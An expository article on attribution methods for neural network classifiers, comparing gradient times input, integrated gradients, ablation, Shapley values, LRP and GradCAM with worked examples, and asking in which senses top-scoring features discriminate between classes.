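# Whether attribution methods for neural networks identify features that discriminate between classes

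## Attribution scores, and four senses in which a feature can discriminate between classes

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. It computes these probabilities using thousands or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it classified a given photograph as "horse". One response is to use attribution methods, which give each feature of the input a score for its part in the output. For images, the software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the picture. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that researchers have proposed dozens of such methods over the last decade.

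Readers tend to assume that the highest-scoring features are the ones that distinguish horses from everything else. According to *Feature salience* (2026), this belief is widespread among both developers and users of the methods. Whether it is true depends on what "distinguish" means. The word has at least four senses, and even in very small examples a feature can distinguish horses in one sense but not in another.

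### From logits to a ranking of features

The word "feature" covers whatever receives a score: a pixel, a table column, a word, or a hidden unit (one of the network's internal variables). The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. If fᵢ is the logit of class i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

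where the sum runs over all the classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for horse, cow and car give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, push this further: one can add any function of the input to all the logits at once, and every prediction stays as it was, while the way each single logit responds to the pixels can change arbitrarily.

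An attribution method takes an input and a single output of the network, usually the logit of one class, and returns one number per feature, its attribution score. Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image that represents the absence of the features. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the performance of gradient-based methods varied considerably depending on whether the output was the logit or the softmax probability.

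Analysts can rank features by signed score or by absolute score. Suppose that for the class "horse" a mane scores +3, some grass +1 and a steering wheel −4. A signed ranking puts the mane first and the steering wheel last. An absolute ranking puts the steering wheel first because it has the largest effect, though that effect is against "horse". A ranking can also describe either one input or a whole dataset. To rank features over a dataset, analysts commonly average the absolute scores across many inputs; averaging the signed scores would give zero to a feature that scores +3 on half of the inputs and −3 on the other half.

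In practice, people use the ranking of features far more than the scores themselves. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who work with these tools for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-one said the set of top features, typically the top five to ten, was the most critical information they relied on, and 18 also looked carefully at the order. All but one thought the raw values from different methods were not directly comparable.

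These habits lead to two measures of agreement between rankings. Spearman rank correlation compares the whole order. With n features and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and near 0 for unrelated orders. Top-k overlap is the fraction of top-k features that the two lists share. Krishna and colleagues take the top k by absolute score.

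The two measures can disagree badly. If a second ranking of ten features swaps the first feature with the third and the second with the fourth, the Spearman correlation is still 0.90, but the top-2 overlap is 0. If the second ranking instead keeps the top two and reverses the other eight, the overlap is 1 and the correlation falls to −0.02. Overlap should also be compared with chance, because two random rankings of ten features share, on average, half of their top five. Neither measure uses the class labels, so two rankings can agree perfectly even if neither has much to do with class differences.

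### Four meanings of "discriminates between classes"

In the most literal sense, *class sensitivity*, a feature discriminates between classes if its attribution score changes when a different class is explained for the same input. In a photograph of a dog and a cat on a sofa, the pixels of the dog's muzzle might score high for "dog" and low for "cat", while the sofa's pixels score about the same for both. Only the muzzle would then discriminate between the two classes in this sense.

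A feature makes a *contrastive contribution* when it affects the classifier's choice by moving one class's logit relative to the logits of other classes. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a black-footed albatross, to which a network assigned a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar, another seabird, and 0.221 for albatross. (By the softmax formula, the two logits differed by about 1.2.) GradCAM, a widely used heatmap method, highlighted the bird for both classes. This is correct for each logit, since both depended on the bird, but it leaves the choice between the two species mostly unexplained.

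Suppose that the body of the bird adds 5 to both logits and the bill adds 1 to the fulmar logit only. The body then does not change the ratio of the two probabilities, while the bill multiplies it by about 2.7, even though the body's score is five times the bill's. The body may matter a great deal when the alternative is "sparrow", so a contrastive contribution always needs a named alternative or some weighting of several. A network with only two classes can use a single output, and Wang and Wang show that this output acts as the difference between two logits, so an attribution of it is already contrastive.

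Class sensitivity and contrastive contribution coincide when a method's signed scores for the difference between two logits equal the difference between its scores for each. Ordinary processing of the scores, such as taking absolute values or rescaling, can make them differ. If a striped flank adds 2 to the zebra logit and subtracts 2 from the horse logit, its absolute score is 2 for either class. The score has no class sensitivity, even though the flank changes the difference between the logits by 4. Rescaling can have the opposite effect. If a patch of grass adds 1 to both logits, and the highest raw score is 4 for zebra and 2 for horse, then rescaling each heatmap to a maximum of 1 gives the grass 0.25 in the zebra map and 0.5 in the horse map. Its score now depends on the class, but the grass doesn't change the difference between the logits.

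*Class information* leaves the network out altogether. A feature has it if the feature, taken alone, has a statistical association with the label. The usual measure is mutual information, which rests on entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, the average uncertainty about a variable in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between a label and a feature is, in the form that *A New Technique for AI Explainability using Feature Association Map* (2026) uses,

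I(feature; label) = H(label) + H(feature) − H(label and feature together),

and it is zero only if the two are independent. Let the label be the toss of a fair coin and the feature a friend's report of it. A friend who always reports correctly gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. A friend who tosses a second coin and reports that one gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. A friend who is right three times in four gives about 0.19 bits, which is less than most people would guess.

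*Feature salience* recounts a well-known case in which a photographer's watermark appeared in a set of car and horse pictures and turned out to be specific to one class. Suppose that half of the pictures show horses, and that one horse picture in five carries the watermark and no car picture does. The watermark then has about 0.11 bits of mutual information with the class. This value is low even though the watermark identifies the class wherever it appears, because mutual information is an average over the whole dataset and nine pictures in ten have no watermark. An attribution score is computed for a single picture, so there is no reason to expect it to be similar in size to the mutual information.

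*Conditional class information* is what a feature adds about the label once one knows the other features. Formally it is the drop in the remaining uncertainty about the label, H(label | others) − H(label | others and the feature). Imagine photographs of tomatoes, labelled ripe or unripe, that someone took under lamps of varying colour with a white card beside the fruit. If the choice of lamp had nothing to do with ripeness, the card by itself has no class information. Together with the colour of the fruit it has some, because it shows how much of the redness came from the lamp. (Statisticians call a feature that helps in this way a suppressor variable.)

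Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, use two examples to show that neither kind of information implies the other. In the first, the features are two independent fair coins and the label records whether exactly one of them shows heads. Either coin alone gives 0 bits about the label, since the label is equally likely to be yes or no whatever that coin shows. Once one coin is known, the other gives the full 1 bit. In the second example, one feature fixes the label exactly and another is a noisy copy of the first. The copy gives information about the label on its own but adds none once the first feature is known.

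This problem can arise even when features are independent, as the coins are. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) proves that if a feature is independent of all the others and has no conditional class information, then it has no class information either. The converse is false, because a feature that is independent of all the others can have conditional class information without having class information.

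Which kind matters depends on the question. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, a doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease, which concerns class information. The doctor may instead want to know whether a certain biomarker is worth measuring when they already have measurements of the others, which concerns conditional class information. Ewald and colleagues add that no single importance score can give insight into both.

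### The trained model and the data

Class sensitivity and contrastive contribution concern the trained model, and are computed from the network and an input without using the true labels. Class sensitivity also depends on the attribution method, so scores that don't change with the class may reflect a defect in the method, even when the model's logits for different classes depend on quite different pixels. Class information and its conditional form concern the data and don't depend on any trained network.

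A feature's class information can't be inferred from its contrastive contribution, or vice versa. If a network ignores the watermark and recognises horses by their shape, the watermark still has 0.11 bits of class information, but its contrastive contribution is zero. High accuracy doesn't rule this out or confirm it. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a model that is right on every example in a dataset need not have learned the true labelling rule.

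The gap is especially clear when features are duplicated. Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which two features are always equal and the model averages them. Neither feature adds information once the other is known, so the conditional information of each is zero. The model still depends on both. Its output is 0 when both are 0, and 1 when the first is 2 and the second is 0, although that second input never occurs in the data. A model that used only the first feature would make identical predictions on every input that does occur, but it should receive a different attribution.

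A score is faithful to the model if it reflects how the model's output depends on the feature. Even for a good model, a faithful score need not be right about the data. Suppose the model in the tomato example computes the redness of the fruit minus the redness of the card. When the lamps are chosen at random, the card has no class information, and the subtraction corrects for the lighting. In a second set of photographs, taken under constant light, the photographer happened to lay unripe fruit mostly on reddish cards, so the card does have class information and the subtraction uses it. The model computes the same function in both cases, so for a given photograph and a fixed baseline, a faithful method must return the same score for the card. A reader therefore cannot tell from the score whether the card has class information.

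The watermark case has the same structure. The heatmap was evidence that the network responded to the watermark. A separate finding, about the pictures, was that the watermark was specific to one class. *Feature salience* objects to how these two findings were combined into a single story about what heatmaps can reveal.

Raskutti and colleagues prove that a model does not depend on a feature exactly when the feature has no conditional class information, provided that the model's function determines the outcome without noise, no feature is redundant given the others, and the function is smooth enough. These conditions are hard to meet for images, because neighbouring pixels are close to redundant and a class label that jumps from one value to another as a pixel varies will generally break the smoothness condition.

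Some methods let the analyst choose whether the scores describe the model or the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of Shapley values, which score a feature by its average marginal effect over all sets of the other features. To fill in the features missing from a set, the interventional version draws values without regard to the known features, while the observational version draws values that are plausible given the known ones. For a linear model of five-year mortality that did not use body mass index, the interventional score of body mass index was zero, but the observational score was not, because body mass index correlates with features that the model did use. The zero is faithful to the model, but it does not show that body mass index has no bearing on mortality.

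Their two further experiments favoured different versions. In the first, loan applicants "improved" their top-ranked features by setting them to the average, and the model's predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. In the second, the task was to find the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated drug response, and the observational ranking recovered more of them. Part of this advantage came from using a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. With an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes, the model already shared some of the credit among them.

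Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the application, and that fidelity to the model is best for most uses. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) disagree that it is best for most uses. They argue that diagnosing a model, making a scientific discovery and finding something to intervene on all require what they call the statistical association property, meaning that any feature with a non-zero score must be associated with the label. Fidelity to the model alone does not guarantee this. Both sides can accept it as the aim for the loan applicant who only wants a different answer from the bank's model. Haufe and colleagues grant that recommendations of this kind are relevant to changing the model's output, but they would not expect the same changes to make the applicant more likely to repay.

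## How attribution methods divide one output among the inputs

The main attribution methods already disagree about a network with a single unit. Take a unit that adds two features, subtracts 1, and returns the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Units that cut off at zero in this way, called rectified linear units (ReLUs), are common in image classifiers. The constant −1 is the unit's bias. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and if either feature drops to 0 the output does too, so the unit detects the two features occurring together. With (0, 0) as the baseline, where the output is also 0, some methods give each feature a score of 1 and others give each 0.5. The scores differ because the methods calculate different things, not because either calculation is faulty.

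### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the features. Gradient times input multiplies each by the value of its feature:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can change which input gets the larger attribution. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, the effects of adding one more unit of money to each investment. If the investor has put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second,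 the products are 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the predicted capital comes from the first.

At (1, 1) the threshold unit is active and both gradients are 1, so each feature scores 1. The scores add up to 2, twice the output, because the method extends the slope at (1, 1) down to (0, 0), although the true slope is 0 once x₁ + x₂ falls below 1. The mismatch is much larger relative to the output just above the threshold. At (0.51, 0.51) the output is 0.02, but each feature scores 0.51.

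Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In practice, the software computes the gradient at a number of points on the line, averages the results, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change along the line. For the threshold unit, the line runs through the points (t, t). The gradient is 0 until t = 0.5 and 1 after that, so for the input (1, 1) its average is 0.5 and each feature's score is 0.5. For the input (0.51, 0.51), each score is 0.01.

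These scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This holds because, over any small step along the line, the change in the output is the sum over the features of gradient times step, and the integral adds up these changes for each feature. With finitely many points, the equality is only approximate. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) used five steps from each of five random starting points near zero, partly to smooth out noise in the gradients.

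Integrated gradients uses a straight line from the baseline to the input, but other paths also give complete scores, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes. Suppose x₁ rises from 0 to 1 first and x₂ follows. The output stays at 0 on the first leg and rises to 1 on the second, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. They prove corrected versions, in which completeness and three other conditions identify path methods as a group, and still stronger conditions are needed to identify the straight line.

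### Ablation and Shapley values

Ablation replaces one feature at a time by its baseline value and records the drop:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ).

Removing either feature from the threshold unit takes its output from 1 to 0, so ablation gives each feature a score of 1. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that feature alone. The scores add up to 2 because the unit needs both features and ablation counts the same loss twice.

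When either feature alone is enough, ablation errs in the other direction and assigns too little credit. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). At (1, 1), ablation gives both features 0 because removing either one leaves the output at 1. Gradient times input also gives both features 0 because the function is flat there.

On images, analysts usually remove square patches, and the result depends on the patch size. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, only the larger patches produced a map that concentrated on the main subject. Ablation is also slow, because each patch requires another forward pass. With patches of 32 × 32 pixels on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, Samek and colleagues computed 2.4 explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 204 for LRP.

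Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. With d features, and v(S) for the output when only the features in a set S are present,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − 1 − |S|)! / d! ] · ( v(S with i added) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The weight in square brackets is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. One can therefore read the formula as a procedure: reveal the features in random order, note how much the output changes when each one appears, and average over all orders. In the threshold unit, x₁ adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which averages to 0.5. In the function where either feature is enough, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, again averaging to 0.5. Within every order the changes add up to the full output minus the output with nothing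 present, so the averages do too, and Shapley values are complete.

The exact calculation needs v(S) for every set, which for 20 features means more than a million evaluations, so SHAP estimators approximate it. The most direct estimators average over a limited number of random orders. Kernel SHAP samples sets of features, records the output for each, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which features are present. The model's coefficients are the scores. A set of s features gets the weight (d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s)), where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size, so very small and very large sets get the most weight. For the threshold unit, the fit must give 0 with neither feature and 1 with both, so the coefficients sum to 1. The observed output with either feature alone is 0, and the closest fit to those two outputs gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5.

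Deep SHAP, an estimator designed for neural networks, builds on DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT runs a backward pass that replaces each unit's gradient with a ratio, the change in the unit's output between baseline and input divided by the change in its summed input. In the threshold unit, the summed input goes from −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 0.5 and the scores are again 0.5 and 0.5. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT loses completeness when a network multiplies two units together, as some recurrent networks do.

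### What stands in for a missing feature

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using a black image as the baseline for images and, for text, replacing each word's vector with zeros. They note that most networks have a baseline for which the prediction is near zero. With such a baseline, the scores add up to nearly the whole output.

Baselines with near-zero predictions can still give different scores. The threshold unit also returns 0 at (1, 0). With that point as the baseline, x₁ doesn't differ from its baseline value, so integrated gradients, Shapley values and ablation all give x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. For the same reason, a black baseline gives every black pixel of a black horse a score of 0, even if the network relies on the dark outline. One remedy is to average the scores over many baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged scores sum to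 the output minus the mean prediction over the baselines. If the four corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equally likely baselines, the mean prediction is 0.25 and integrated gradients give each feature 0.375.

The replacement values can also come from data. Kernel SHAP software typically takes them from a set of example rows, independently of the features still present, as in the interventional Shapley values of Chen and colleagues. Samek and colleagues note that the paper that introduced SHAP used the observational version, which defines v(S) as the expected output conditional on the features still present. In their comparison of methods, Samek and colleagues set missing features to zero so that the scores depend only on the model.

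Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, both 0 in half of the rows and both 1 in the other half. Ablating x₁ at (1, 1) independently of x₂ replaces its value with one from a random row. The output is then 0 or 1 with equal chance, so x₁ scores 0.5. Conditional ablation takes the value only from rows in which x₂ is 1. x₁ is also 1 in those rows, so the output doesn't change and x₁ scores 0.

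If we add a third feature, x₃, that always equals the other two but doesn't affect the unit's output, the Shapley values with independent replacement are 0.25, 0.25 and 0. With conditional replacement, all three features score 1/6, because the value of any one determines the other two. Both sets of scores are complete, since each adds up to 0.5, the difference between the output (1) and the average output over the data (0.5).

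Independent replacement feeds the unit inputs such as (0, 1) that never occur in the data, and training does not directly constrain a network's output on them. Conditional replacement avoids these inputs but requires a good model of how the features depend on one another, which is hard to build for images. A classifier can respond to grey patches as it would to objects or edges, and Samek and colleagues mention filling the removed region with a generative model as an improvement.

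### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the value of one logit backwards through the network, one layer at a time, without removing anything. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines LRP by a conservation requirement that the relevances in every layer sum to the output being explained.

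The computation begins with an ordinary forward pass that stores the activation aⱼ of every unit. The chosen logit receives its own value as relevance and the other logits receive 0. Each unit k then splits its relevance Rₖ among the units that feed it, and each of those adds up what it gets from above. In the basic rule, often called LRP-0, the split follows the contributions zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ, where wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection:

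Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ, with zₖ the sum of all contributions to unit k, including its bias.

The threshold unit receives contributions of 1 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and −1 from the bias, which sum to 1. Its relevance of 1 therefore splits into the same three amounts, and the total is conserved only if the bias is counted. In a deep network, the biases' share can be very large. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, treat each bias as an extra input with the value 1. On 200 photographs classified by VGG-16, they found that the basic rule assigned an average of 92% of the logit to the biases and 8% to the pixels.

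The basic rule and gradient times input both give 1 and 1 because, as Ancona and colleagues prove, the two methods give the same attributions on any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. The basic rule therefore has the same instability near thresholds. When Gibaru and Nyiri added barely perceptible noise to 40 photographs, the basic rule's maps changed by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for three other rules.

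The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the sign of zₖ:

Rⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ.

This prevents the scores from becoming extremely large when the positive and negative contributions to a unit nearly cancel, but a fraction ε / (|zₖ| + ε) of the relevance disappears at each unit. With ε = 0.25, the threshold unit passes 0.8 to each feature and −0.8 to the bias, and loses 0.2.

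The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Write zⱼₖ⁺ for the positive part of a contribution, zⱼₖ⁻ for the size of its negative part, and zₖ⁺ and zₖ⁻ for their sums. Then

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α · zⱼₖ⁺ / zₖ⁺ + β · zⱼₖ⁻ / zₖ⁻) · Rₖ, with α + β = 1.

With α = 1 and β = 0, known as the z⁺ rule, only positive contributions count, so each feature of the threshold unit gets 0.5 and the bias gets nothing. With α = 2 and β = −1 (some texts write β with the opposite sign), the features get 1 each and the bias gets −1. LRP can return either of the two answers on this unit, depending on the α and β the analyst chooses. Analysts also mix rules within one network. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* reports using the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional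 ones.

The alpha-beta rule conserves relevance only if every unit receives both positive and negative contributions, a condition that Gibaru and Nyiri say the literature leaves implicit. With α = 2, a unit that receives only positive contributions passes on twice its relevance because no negative share offsets the excess. In their small example network, a unit with relevance 12 passes on 24, and the inputs and biases receive a total of 18, although the output is 6. Their corrected version uses the z⁺ rule at such units, which brings the total back to 6.

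Conservation is a weak requirement. Bach and colleagues give a rule for a linear classifier that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The shares add up to the output, but every feature gets the same sign as the prediction, including features that count against it.

### Relevance propagation as optimal transport

Gibaru and Nyiri try to justify these rules by deriving them from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass from one place to another as efficiently as possible. They describe relevance as a conserved flow through the network's active connections, meaning that as much must leave each hidden unit as enters it. Each rule corresponds to a reference, a set of numbers from the forward pass that gives the proportions in which a unit should split its relevance. Their central theorem states that exactly one conserved flow has zero relative entropy (a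 measure of mismatch between proportions) from the reference. LRP computes this flow. Taking all the contributions as the reference gives the basic rule, and taking only their positive parts gives the z⁺ rule.

The minimum is always zero, so the optimal flow copies the reference's proportions at every unit. The theorem is therefore closer to a restatement of the rules than to an independent argument for any of them. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that it doesn't select a reference or guarantee faithful scores. It does provide a common form for the rules and a way to build new ones. Their new rule compares flows connection by connection instead of unit by unit. It took 22 seconds per image on VGG-16, compared with 0.16 for the z⁺ rule, and did worse on their test of faithfulness.

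They also state that relevance describes how the output is shared among the inputs, not how the output would respond if the inputs changed. In the threshold unit, the z⁺ rule gives x₁ a relevance of 0.5, but removing x₁ reduces the output from 1 to 0. To measure the response, they blurred patches of 200 photographs, once from the most relevant patch down and once from the least relevant up, and computed the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area means that the map orders the patches better. The z⁺ rule reached 0.431, the basic rule 0.053 and a random map −0.001. Both rules conserved the logit to within rounding error, so conservation can't explain why the z⁺ rule ordered the patches well while the basic rule did barely better than chance.

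### GradCAM

GradCAM scores positions in a late convolutional layer instead of individual pixels. Such a layer consists of channels, each a coarse grid that records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. The method computes the gradient of the class logit with respect to every value Aₖ(p) of channel k at position p, averages these gradients over the n positions to get one weight per channel, and adds up the weighted channels:

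wₖ = (1/n) Σ_p ∂f/∂Aₖ(p), map(p) = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ(p)).

The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. If x₁ and x₂ are two positions in a single channel, the threshold unit gives w = 1 and a map of 1 and 1, the same as gradient times input. Averaging the gradients can hide differences between positions, as with the function 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), where gradient times input gives 3 and 1 but GradCAM gives 2 and 2. GradCAM also sets negative values to 0, which removes evidence against the class from the map, so its scores don't generally add up to the logit.

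### What completeness guarantees

For the threshold unit at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0) where the method uses one, the results are as follows.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Bias | Sum over features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Ablation | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| GradCAM (one channel) | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| LRP, basic rule | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
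| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1 |

The bias causes all of the disagreement between the methods. Without it, the unit would return 2 at (1, 1), and every method in the table would attribute 1 to each input, as it would for a linear model. Samek and colleagues prove part of this for deep ReLU networks by showing that, without biases, integrated gradients from a zero baseline equal gradient times input.

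Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values are complete for any baseline, meaning that their scores sum to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Under the basic and z⁺ rules, LRP scores sum to the logit if the relevance assigned to biases is included and no unit's denominator is zero. Gradient times input and ablation do not generally have this property. Completeness ensures that no part of the output is omitted or counted twice, so a reader can add up the scores of the pixels in a region and treat the sum as that region's share.

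These methods divide the score of one class among the inputs. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes LRP as redistributing each class's score separately, with the relevance in every layer summing to that score. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* starts the redistribution before the softmax, when the classes have not yet been compared. A complete method must therefore divide the whole logit, including any part that the other logits share.

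Suppose the horse logit is 4x₁ plus the output of the threshold unit, and the cow logit is 4x₁. At (1, 1) the logits are 5 and 4. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the horse logit into 4.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, a ratio of nine to one. But the term 4x₁ cancels in the softmax. Only the threshold unit favours horse over cow, and both methods divide its output equally between the two features. The large score of x₁ is correct for the horse logit, since completeness requires the scores to include the 4 contributed by 4x₁.

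The same thing happens with photographs. In an example from Samek and colleagues, a picture contains a passenger car and a locomotive, and LRP applied to the logit for "passenger car" gives positive relevance to both. When they instead explained the log-odds of "passenger car" against all other classes, the locomotive's relevance became negative.

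## Contribution to one class and contribution to the difference between classes

The term that the horse and cow logits shared had a large score but no effect on the choice between the two classes. A linear classifier with three classes and three features is enough to compare ways of removing such shared contributions. The classes are husky, wolf and cat, and the features are how canine the animal's shape is, how blue its eyes are, and how bright the photograph is. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, and every feature equals 1 in the example photograph.

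| | Husky | Wolf | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of canine shape | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Weight of blue eyes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight of brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.876 | 0.119 | 0.006 |

Gradient times input, ablation, integrated gradients and Shapley values all score a feature of a linear model by its weight times its value when the baseline is zero. For the husky logit, the scores are 4, 2 and 1. Canine shape scores highest, although it adds just as much to the wolf logit, and only blue eyes add more to the husky logit than to the wolf logit.

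### The shift argument

Suppose someone adds 10 to the brightness weight of every class. The logits become 17, 15 and 12, but their differences, and so the probabilities, stay the same. This holds for any photograph, because all three logits change by the same amount, ten times the photograph's brightness. The scores for the husky logit, however, are now 4, 2 and 11, so brightness ranks first.

The argument against single-logit attributions has three premises. First, adding the same function of the input to all logits leaves every probability unchanged. Second, this addition can change the single-logit scores by any amount. Third, an explanation of how a classifier distinguishes between classes should be the same for any two classifiers that give identical probabilities on every input. Together, these premises imply that single-logit scores do not explain how a classifier distinguishes between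 classes. The first two premises are mathematical facts, so only the third is open to dispute.

Wang and Wang make the argument with a linear model like this one. Srinivas and Fleuret make the same argument for gradients of any softmax network, and conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies the change to an image classifier. Heatmaps of the logits became strongly distorted and tended to look the same for every class, while heatmaps of the probabilities did not change.

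LRP can also give different attributions for classifiers that make the same predictions. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers, called probes, on top of frozen image networks. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes neither a probe's predictions nor its training loss. The researchers compared two probes that differed only by such a vector, using the grid pointing game. This test joins photographs of different classes into a grid and measures the share of positive attribution for one class that falls in that class's cell. LRP scored 65.7% with one probe and 11.9% with the other.

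These shifts are constructed deliberately, and ordinary training makes large ones less likely. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for softmax classifiers, changes the last-layer weights of the different classes by amounts that sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average weight over the classes unchanged, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrinks that average towards zero. Subtracting the average from each weight in the husky example changes the husky scores to 1.33, 1 and 0. Brightness drops out, but canine shape still comes first. Training tends to remove what all the classes share, but it can leave features that only some of them share, such as the canine shape of huskies and wolves.

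### What a logit attribution does answer

A defender of logit attributions can argue that the third premise is irrelevant. The score of 4 for canine shape correctly explains how the husky logit reached 7, and was never meant to explain why the network chose husky over wolf. In the shifted network, brightness supplies 11 of the husky logit's 17 points, so a method that ranked it lower would be wrong about that network.

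This reply is sound, but it needs a reason for anyone to care about the husky logit by itself. Srinivas and Fleuret supply a possible one. If we define a joint probability for images and classes by

p(x, class i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the total 1, Bayes' rule gives back exactly the softmax. Read this way, and with all classes equally common, the gradient of the husky logit tells us which small changes to the pixels would make the picture more typical of husky pictures. A canine shape does make a picture more typical of huskies, even though it does the same for wolves.

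But the shift also changes this density. Adding the same function of brightness to every logit changes which pictures count as typical without changing any class probability. The training loss depends only on the class probabilities, so the density inside a classifier need not resemble the real distribution of husky pictures.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested whether the resemblance matters by training versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that pulled its density towards the data, and another had a term that pushed it away. They then changed random images until a chosen logit was high, and measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised the results. It recognised 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% from the version with the better density, and 16% from the version with the worse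 one. For a third modified version, whose extra term only penalised large gradients, the figure was 80%.

Srinivas and Fleuret then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked lowest with the image mean and measured accuracy. The gradients of the 73% and 80% versions identified the least relevant pixels best, and those of the 16% version did worst. The gradients of the two better versions also explained the ordinary network better than its own gradients did, which is odd if a gradient mainly describes the network that produced it. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers and recommend judging a ranking by how removing pixels changes probabilities or accuracy, because a change in a logit measures the density and not the classification.

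### A separate sigmoid for each class

Some classifiers replace the softmax with one sigmoid per class, σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), so that each class gets its own probability and a picture can be labeled both "husky" and "cat". Adding 10 to every logit then changes the predictions, so the first premise of the shift argument fails. With the logits of the husky example, the probability of "cat" would rise from 0.88 to above 0.9999. The gradient of each sigmoid is σ(1 − σ) times the gradient of its logit, so on any one picture the two gradients rank the features in the same order.

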